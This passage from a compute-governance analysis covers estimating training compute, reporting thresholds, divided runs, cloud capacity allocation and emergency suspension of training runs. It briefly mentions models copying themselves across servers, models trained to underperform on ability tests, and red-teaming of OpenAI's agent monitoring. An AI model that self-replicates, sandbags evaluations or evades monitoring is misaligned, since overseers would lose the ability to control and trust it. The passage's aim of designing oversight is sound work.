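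The company knows from its bills how many chips the customer rented and for how long, but it has to estimate utilisation. The peak speed depends on whether the customer uses 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers and perfect utilisation, the same rental would allow 6.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. From the bill alone, the company can therefore calculate only an upper limit, which is about six times the likelier figure. Readings from the chips would narrow the range.

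Published estimates also differ. Heim and colleagues say a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation, but by this formula 60,000 chips would complete nearly 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) include a hardware-based method of this kind. In an example quoted in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, 370,000 H100-hours give 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 49%.

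The developer can use a different method, because it knows the model's design:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A regulator could compare the cloud company's estimate of training compute with the developer's. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) warn in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, that honest estimates from the two methods can differ by a factor of two. They would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of a false report.

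That makes it easy to cheat near a threshold. Suppose the start-up reports 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The cloud company's estimate is 2.3 times as high, but the start-up can say it used the other chips for experiments, as developers often do. The comparison would expose a developer who hid nine tenths of a run, but not one who hid half of it to stay below 10<sup>26</sup>.

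### Who has to report a large run

From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Erben and colleagues point out that it also required any company with a computing cluster above a peak speed of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, to report the cluster. President Trump revoked the order, and the main laws that now apply to large runs put their duties on developers.

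| Law | Threshold | Main duties of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with the strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | California's wording since March 2026 | Similar to California's |

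Illinois, like California and New York, has passed a frontier AI law. All three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The thresholds for California and New York come from a comparison by the Center for Data Innovation.

The European notification duty does the most to satisfy SC-3. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. Erben and colleagues suggest counting the two weeks from when the developer commits its chips to the run, which is usually no more than two weeks before training begins. The Commission would then hear about a 90-day run near its start. By contrast, a published safety framework describes how a developer handles large runs in general, and an incident report arrives after something has gone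 wrong.

Californian developers must also assess catastrophic risks and summarise the results every quarter. This is another control action for which Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named in the public record.

In Europe, regulators could check a developer's report against its cloud company's records. Erben and colleagues think a legal duty on cloud companies would be hard to enforce, because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the records as proof of compliance. This would help with understated runs but do little about undeclared ones, since a developer hiding a run would not ask for proof of it. But if most developers provided such records, a regulator could at least ask the others why they had not.

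Recent federal policy focuses on model releases. Under a June 2026 order, the government asks developers for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). By October this had become a licensing system in practice, but the government had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered (Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*). A check before release satisfies SC-4 only if the developer doesn't use the model internally first, and a company could have a new model write code for months without releasing it.

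*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress that would each set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The draft SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards preventing H-2, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as release. It would also let the government limit the inputs used to develop a frontier model, which could include computing power. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

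Outside auditors may arrive sooner, because the White House's SI Force (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the government's term for AI) has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who sees a developer's training plans could satisfy SC-3 for that developer. But a start-up that nobody yet regards as a frontier developer probably won't have an auditor, so its cloud company may be the only outsider with any evidence of its training runs.

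### Divided runs

A developer can hide the size of a run by dividing it among several cloud companies, just as a customer can stay below the remote access threshold.

One remedy is to look at the rate of computing as well as the total. Suppose the start-up rents 40,000 H100s from one company for 45 days and then moves to another. Neither company's total reaches 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, but 40,000 chips could reach it in under three months, and Heim and colleagues argue that this rate alone should attract attention. Looking at the rate wouldn't help if the start-up rented smaller clusters from many companies at once.

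Dividing a training run into parts that run at the same time used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange data constantly. Newer training methods need much less communication. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) concludes that these methods make divided runs significantly more feasible, though nobody knows how likely developers are to try them. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends registering computing clusters, tracking chips and protecting whistleblowers.

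Dividing a run also has disadvantages for the developer. With each additional site, more people know about the run, and a slower run loses value because competitors who start later have better chips and methods.

### Developers that own their data centres

Meta trains frontier models in its own data centres, so no cloud company can provide a second source of information about the training, and Meta controls the machines that would produce the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that whoever controls a chip's software can forge its counters or replay old readings from permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need tamper-resistant hardware in this case, whereas a cloud company can use the counters on machines it runs.

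Other companies in the supply chain still have some information. Nvidia and the server makers have sales records, and satellite images can show a large data centre under construction. The electricity supplier can also provide feedback. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 40,000 of them need up to 28 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how inspectors could use electricity data to find undeclared sites.

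Sales records, satellite images and electricity bills show that a company has a great deal of computing power, but an inspector needs more detailed readings to learn whether it is training a model. The building-level meter is suitable because it sits outside the chips and the operator's software, and an inspector could install one at an existing site. The operator would have to let the inspector in, and none of the laws above clearly requires that.

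### When the cloud company is the developer

Google and SpaceX both rent out computing power and train frontier models, so each would report its own training runs.

When a company both provides cloud computing and develops models, an analyst should draw its cloud division and its model developers as separate controllers under the same management. A single box would hide the problem that the cloud division may know exactly how many chips a run uses, but management can withhold that information. Management has an obvious reason to do so if a report would delay a product. Erben and colleagues note that cloud records are also less useful as an independent check when the cloud provider and the developer are separate but closely integrated companies. A cloud company that depends on one large customer may also hesitate to report that customer.

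Developers can leave gaps in their internal monitoring. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI reports in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

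At a company like Google, an outside auditor could take chip counts directly from the cloud division and compare them with readings from an independent power meter. The auditor would need a contract that management couldn't end because of an unwelcome report.

### Does a run's size still indicate danger?

Monitoring large training runs is worthwhile only if a run's size is related to how dangerous the resulting model is. The machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and ability is becoming less predictable, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones. She also objected that fixed compute thresholds have no clear scientific basis and soon go out of date.

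Better training methods are one reason some training runs go unmonitored, because they reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. If that requirement fell to a third each year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today would take 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> next year and 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> in three years, which is below even the European threshold. Some models already fall below California's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek's models, which American government tests found far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

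Reinforcement learning makes training runs harder to measure and detect. In it, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts the model according to the results. Much of the computing power goes into producing the attempts, which is the same kind of work as serving users, so a cloud company might mistake the run for inference. The classification studies give little evidence that it could avoid this mistake, because Rahman and Tajdari mainly list conventional training and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), and Kimpson and colleagues' detector relies on the regular cycle of chips working in step.

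Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it use more computing power on each question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Heim and colleagues observe that the computing power used for inference indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A cloud company could therefore notice that a customer was running a model on an enormous scale, even if the training run had been fairly small.

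Erben and colleagues accept much of the criticism but defend compute thresholds as a way of deciding which models to examine. A developer can estimate a run's size before it begins, and a cloud company can check the estimate. Ability tests are possible only once the model exists, and a developer can train or prompt a model to do badly on them. The EU AI Act also lets regulators apply the stricter rules to a smaller model because of its abilities and impact. To keep up with reinforcement learning, Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly contributes to changing the model. They also want regulators to keep adjusting the threshold so that it covers roughly the 10 to 20 most advanced models. California's process is slower, with annual reports, starting in 2027, on whether to change its threshold.

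Adjusting the threshold in this way works if the main worry is new abilities, which tend to appear first in the largest models. It works less well for a specific danger, such as help with making a biological weapon. A model with that ability may still be nearly as dangerous in 2029, when it is no longer among the top 20 and many more companies can afford to train one like it. To keep covering such models, the threshold would have to fall over time, and cloud companies would have to ask more and more customers about their work.

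The harm from a mistake depends on what the cloud company must do when a customer crosses the threshold. If the company only asks what the customer is training, a mistake leads to an unnecessary email, and a low threshold does little harm. If the company has to suspend the run, an error of a factor of two could set an honest developer back by weeks.

### Checking a run without reading it

A developer's code and training data are among its most valuable secrets, so a check that exposed them would meet strong resistance. Heim and colleagues propose a procedure that avoids this:

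1. The cloud company lists the clusters it offers that are large enough for frontier training.
2. Any customer who wants one declares what it will use the cluster for.
3. Software compares the declaration with billing records and readings from the cluster.
4. Staff follow up if the two don't match or the software is unsure.

The declaration gives the software one statement to test, which is easier than identifying unknown work. A customer who lies in it also risks penalties.

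Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of its work, and that inspectors later examine the snapshots on a random sample of chips. The paper proves that a developer can't lower its chance of detection by spreading a run over more chips for less time. With twice as many chips and half the time, each chip saves fewer snapshots, but inspectors are more likely to pick a chip that took part. The scheme would help with divided runs if inspectors could sample chips at every site. Erben and colleagues say that the technology isn't available yet and that introducing it worldwide would take a huge joint effort by governments, chipmakers, cloud companies and developers.

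Confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove facts such as which safety tests it ran without revealing the model. Heim and colleagues say a cloud company can't yet verify such details without seeing the customer's code or data.

Power readings can also expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover a model's design and parameters. Their own probe takes readings five million times as often as the slowest meter that Kimpson and colleagues consider adequate. A slow meter on the whole building should reveal far less about any one chip, so a regulator who only wants to know whether a large run is under way has good reason to start there.

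## Allocating computing power and cutting customers off

A company that supplies computing power can prevent a large training run by refusing capacity, or stop one by withdrawing it, whereas a power meter can only show that a run is under way. Deciding who gets capacity is probably the strongest power that compute companies have, since a developer can't train a frontier model without it. Safety rules hardly regulate this power. Export law restricts sales to certain foreign customers, and the European and Californian laws impose duties on developers. None of them requires Nvidia or Amazon to consider an American developer's safety record before supplying it with 100,000 chips.

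### How developers get capacity

A frontier developer has to arrange most of its computing power years ahead, because data centres take a long time to build and suppliers sell much of their output before it exists. A large deal often goes like this:

1. A chip designer books production at TSMC and promises many of the chips to its largest buyers.
2. A cloud company orders chips and finds a site with enough electricity.
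3. A developer signs a contract for several years, with a minimum payment that it owes even if the chips stand idle.
4. The cloud company hands over the capacity in blocks, or *tranches*, as it finishes each one.

Anthropic had to disclose its contracts in 2026 when it applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's 2 November filing listed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that an amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion.

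The terms vary a good deal. In the table, the terms for the three largest cloud companies come from Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). The SpaceX terms come from Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and the terms for equipment leases involving the chip company Broadcom come from KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*.

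| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | The same, and Anthropic can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel only if Microsoft breaks the contract, or for tranches it has not delivered |
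| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion, as of September | Not given | Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults |
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | May 2026 to May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

A developer that orders too little computing power has to find more at short notice. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned for tenfold growth in 2026, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualized rate of 80 times in the first quarter. In May it rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic says that computing power on short-term deals "currently costs significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic can afford the difference, but a new developer that suppliers don't trust with a ten-year contract may not be able to.

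About $449 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls between 2031 and 2045. Suppliers are therefore promising capacity for models that nobody has designed yet, and they cannot test those models before making the promise.

### Safety as a condition of supply

Once allocation appears in the model as a control action, the analyst can write down a hazard that the narrower models miss:

- Hazard H-3: A supplier provides the computing power for a frontier training run to a developer that lacks the safety measures the run needs [L-1].
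- Safety constraint SC-5: Suppliers must not provide this computing power until someone independent has confirmed that the measures are in place [H-3].

H-3 can occur even if the supplier's staff make no mistakes. Suppose two developers want the same 40,000 H100s. One has an outside auditor and a tested plan for stopping a dangerous run. The other has neither but offers $3.10 per chip-hour instead of $3.00, which is worth another $35 million a year. A sales team instructed to rank customers by price, length of contract and ability to pay will choose the second developer.

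SpaceX's deal with Anthropic shows that a supplier can take safety into account. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that he had met senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure their model Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. In posts quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Musk promised computing power to AI companies "taking the right steps". He also said SpaceXAI had already moved its own training elsewhere, so the chips were available. Musk's posts gave no criteria, so another developer could not tell from them how to qualify.

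Tranches offer a better opportunity. A cloud company could hand over each one only after an auditor had confirmed, within the past few months, that the developer's safety measures were working, so the company would have evidence on which to base its decision. The external auditors that the White House wants frontier developers to hire by the end of 2026 could provide this confirmation. But the condition has to be in the contract from the start, because if Microsoft held back a tranche on its own initiative, Anthropic could cancel that tranche and buy from another supplier. Few cloud companies will insist on such a condition unless the law imposes it on all of them.

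### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Several suppliers also own part of the developers they supply. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply it with computing capacity that Anthropic expects to be worth more than $20 billion. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by April 2026, when it promised up to $25 billion more and Anthropic committed to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud, according to InterCapital. OpenAI similarly depends on Microsoft, a major shareholder. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on a leaked financial statement.

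These investments help developers pay for capacity they could not otherwise afford, but they also give a supplier reasons not to restrain its customer. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's service, it would risk both the value of its shares in Anthropic and a contract that Sean puts at about 19% of its cloud division's order backlog.

An investor has some reason to want caution, because a disaster could make its shares worthless. But it can lose no more than its stake and its contracts, while most of the harm would fall on other people. It may also have little formal say. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) states that the company's Class N shares have no votes in most matters and are held mainly by its strategic business partners.

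Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models that compete with Anthropic's. A cloud company may overlook a real safety problem because it has invested in the developer, or be too ready to find one because it competes with the developer. Anthropic warned possible shareholders that the three companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own. Those incentives also give reason to doubt that the companies are fit to judge a developer's safety without outside help.

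### Concentration through contracts

A few very large contracts could also leave too little capacity for anyone else. *STPA Analysis of Frontier AI as a Sociotechnical System* argues that competition authorities are badly placed to notice this. They look for concentration in mergers, while in AI it happens through long exclusive contracts for computing power, deals between chip designers and their largest buyers, and rights to connect data centres to the electricity grid. Companies sign such contracts every few months, but authorities take years to gather evidence of harm.

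The actual inquiries support only part of this. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that the US Federal Trade Commission and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority were looking into partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. The American inquiry examined the contracts, and in January 2025 the commission's staff reported that developers had to spend much of the money they received from a cloud company on that company's services, and that the partnerships could make it harder to switch suppliers. But the inquiry was a study, and it changed none of the contracts.

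The British authority reviewed the partnerships under its merger powers. It decided in 2024 that Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic did not qualify for a merger investigation, and reached the same conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in March 2025. This supports the chapter's argument better than the American study does, although the obstacle was the authority's powers rather than its knowledge. Competition law on both sides of the Atlantic also covers exclusive contracts that shut out rivals, but an authority has to prove the harm, which is slow.

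It is less clear that anyone has been shut out. Anthropic buys from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, SpaceX and several smaller companies, so its contracts can't all be exclusive. Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing power still goes to users other than the top five developers. The high price of short-term capacity is a sign of scarcity, but scarcity could raise prices even in a market with many buyers.

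The chapter proposes three remedies. Suppliers would have to reserve part of their most advanced output for customers other than frontier developers, authorities would get a short period to review long-term contracts when progress is rapid, and merger law would cover contracts that shut out competitors. A reserved share could help universities and independent safety researchers, who need chips to study dangerous models. It could also help a start-up with no safety staff, so a reserve without a safety condition might lead to more of the unmonitored runs described under H-2.

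### How Microsoft cut off an Israeli military unit

Allocating computing power includes withdrawing it, and the best-documented case of withdrawal concerns surveillance. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the Israeli military intelligence unit Unit 8200 was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder, leaked documents mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear whether all of it belonged to Unit 8200.

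Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 15 August 2025 the company announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling (Microsoft, 2025). On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of the Israeli defence ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). According to JNS, the Guardian called it the first known case of an American technology company withdrawing services from the Israeli military since the Gaza war began.

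The investigators read Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, and found that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands. This supported parts of the Guardian's story. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft's privacy commitments rule that out in such an investigation. Microsoft could see how much the ministry stored and where, but could not check for itself whether the files were phone calls. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access. As with the TSMC dies in Huawei's processor, the decisive feedback came from people outside the control structure.

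Microsoft disabled these services 50 days after the article appeared, having not done so after an earlier review that year. It told the ministry about its decision and gave it a chance to show that it had kept to the terms. That was fair to the customer, but according to press reports at the time, which Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* mentions, the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. If these reports were correct, Microsoft ended its own part in the surveillance, but the surveillance continued.

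The suspension was narrow. Microsoft continued its other work for the ministry, including language translation, and its cybersecurity work for the Israeli government. Human Rights Watch (2025), with Amnesty International and other groups, asked Microsoft to also suspend other business that contributed to abuses. Microsoft has since promised to review national security contracts more closely before signing them, to review them periodically afterwards, and to give employees an anonymous channel for reporting misuse. Microsoft says its chief executive had not known what kind of data the unit meant to store, so employee reports may be the most useful of these measures. Head office can learn from them what a customer is doing without anyone opening the customer's files.

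### Suspending a training run in an emergency

If a developer had started a 90-day training run on the day the Guardian's article appeared, the run would have been more than half finished when Microsoft acted. To stop a dangerous run in time, a cloud company needs to arrange four things beforehand: the authority to act, a trigger for acting, a way to act quickly and a way to resume.

A law or a contract can give a supplier the authority to cut a customer off, but some contracts take that authority away. In the Broadcom leases, neither side can cancel unless the other defaults, so the owner of the equipment has no right to take it back over a safety failure that doesn't count as a default. The 90 days' notice in the SpaceX deal is too long, because 220,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed could complete nearly seven training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in that time. Musk wrote that SpaceX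 could also reclaim the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release did not mention this right (Fortune, 2026), and the passage of SpaceX's securities filing that Willison quotes mentions only the 90 days' notice.

A cloud company would find it difficult to decide when to cut a customer off because it can see how large a run is but not how dangerous it is. Heim and colleagues suggest disabling an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm, and a cloud company might notice that in its network traffic. For most other dangers, it would depend on a warning from the developer's staff, an auditor or a regulator.

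Technicians can stop a run in minutes, but deciding to do so can take weeks if nobody knows whose decision it is. The contract should name someone on duty at each company, day and night, and specify who decides if they disagree.

Resuming is easier than it sounds. Training software regularly saves *checkpoints*, copies of the unfinished model, and a developer can restart from the latest one. If the start-up with 40,000 H100s saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop destroys at most 40,000 chip-hours of work, or $120,000 at $3 each. The idle chips cost much more:

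40,000 chips × 24 hours × $3 ≈ $2.9 million a day

A small company can survive a pause of a few hours after a false alarm, but a pause of several weeks could ruin it. It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for a short pause than for a long one.

| How the action is unsafe | The cloud company's suspension |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give it | The developer's safety lead warns that the model is copying itself to other servers, and the cloud company does nothing because the customer is too valuable |
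| The controller gives it when it is dangerous | The cloud company closes the developer's whole account, and a hospital loses the AI system that its doctors use |
| The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The cloud company shuts down the programs that monitor the model before it shuts down the model, or acts after the developer has downloaded the finished model |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | The cloud company restores service on the strength of a promise, or never restores it because nobody has the job of reviewing the case |

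The hospital is at risk because the cloud company sees only the developer's account and probably doesn't know that the hospital is the developer's customer, or that it exists at all. Developers could reduce the danger by running their training and their customer services on separate clusters. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). About four fifths of that spending was therefore on work that a suspension could interrupt, if the clusters were separate, without cutting off the people who use Anthropic's models.

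If the cloud company cuts off computing power for all research at once, the developer's safety team can't study the model that caused the alarm, because its tests also count as research. The contract should list the safety team's servers separately and require the cloud company to keep them running.

No single cloud company can stop a developer that uses several, as Anthropic does, so an emergency order would have to reach all of them, probably through the government. Anthropic is also moving towards its own data centres and chips that it leases directly. As these provide more of its computing power, the cloud companies will have less to switch off, and a law that gave duties only to them would gradually become less effective.

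### Should private companies hold this power?

Smith defended the decision by pointing out that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. On this view, no company should have to keep supplying a customer that is doing serious harm. A company can also act when governments can't or won't, and in this case the customer was part of a government. Human rights groups go further and say companies have a responsibility to withdraw from involvement in serious abuses.

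Critics object that the company writes the rules, investigates the breach and decides the penalty, and that the customer has no independent body to appeal to. Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harming humanity, and calls the clause a new supply risk for Anthropic. Musk later described the agreement as a 180-day lease, after which either side could cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, this leaves SpaceX free to take the chips back to train its own model, Grok. If SpaceX did so and cited safety, outsiders would have trouble telling whether that was the real reason. A government could also privately press a cloud company to drop a customer the government disliked, and so avoid defending the decision in court.

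The critics are right about the danger, but a company that owns the machines will be able to switch them off whatever the law says. Leaving this power unregulated doesn't give it to anyone more accountable. The power is also easier to limit than a kill switch built into chips, because a cloud company can suspend only the machines it operates. The better solution is to let companies pause a run briefly and require a public body to approve any longer pause.

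The regulatory intermediary role that Heim and colleagues propose would partly achieve this, for example by requiring a cloud company to refuse large-scale access to a developer that lacks a required licence. In the United States, the draft SAFE AI Act could have a similar effect through its power to limit the inputs for a frontier model. In Europe, the Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to give reasons when they suspend a customer over illegal content or a breach of their terms.

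Contracts could supply the detail sooner. A cloud company and a developer could agree that:

- certain listed events allow a pause of up to 72 hours, which for a 90-day run is about 3% of the rental;
- the cloud company gives its reasons in writing within a day;
- hospitals, emergency services and the developer's safety team keep their access;
- an independent auditor has to confirm the pause if the cloud company also trains competing models;
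- the cloud company owes no damages for a mistake made in good faith.

Without the last term, a cautious lawyer would advise the cloud company to wait for certainty, and the pause would come too late.

The parties also have to decide what happens after 72 hours if the regulator has not replied. Restoring service automatically could let a dangerous run restart, but keeping it off could bankrupt an innocent developer. The default could depend on the trigger. A run that the developer merely failed to report would restart, while a model that had tried to copy itself would stay off until someone had examined it.
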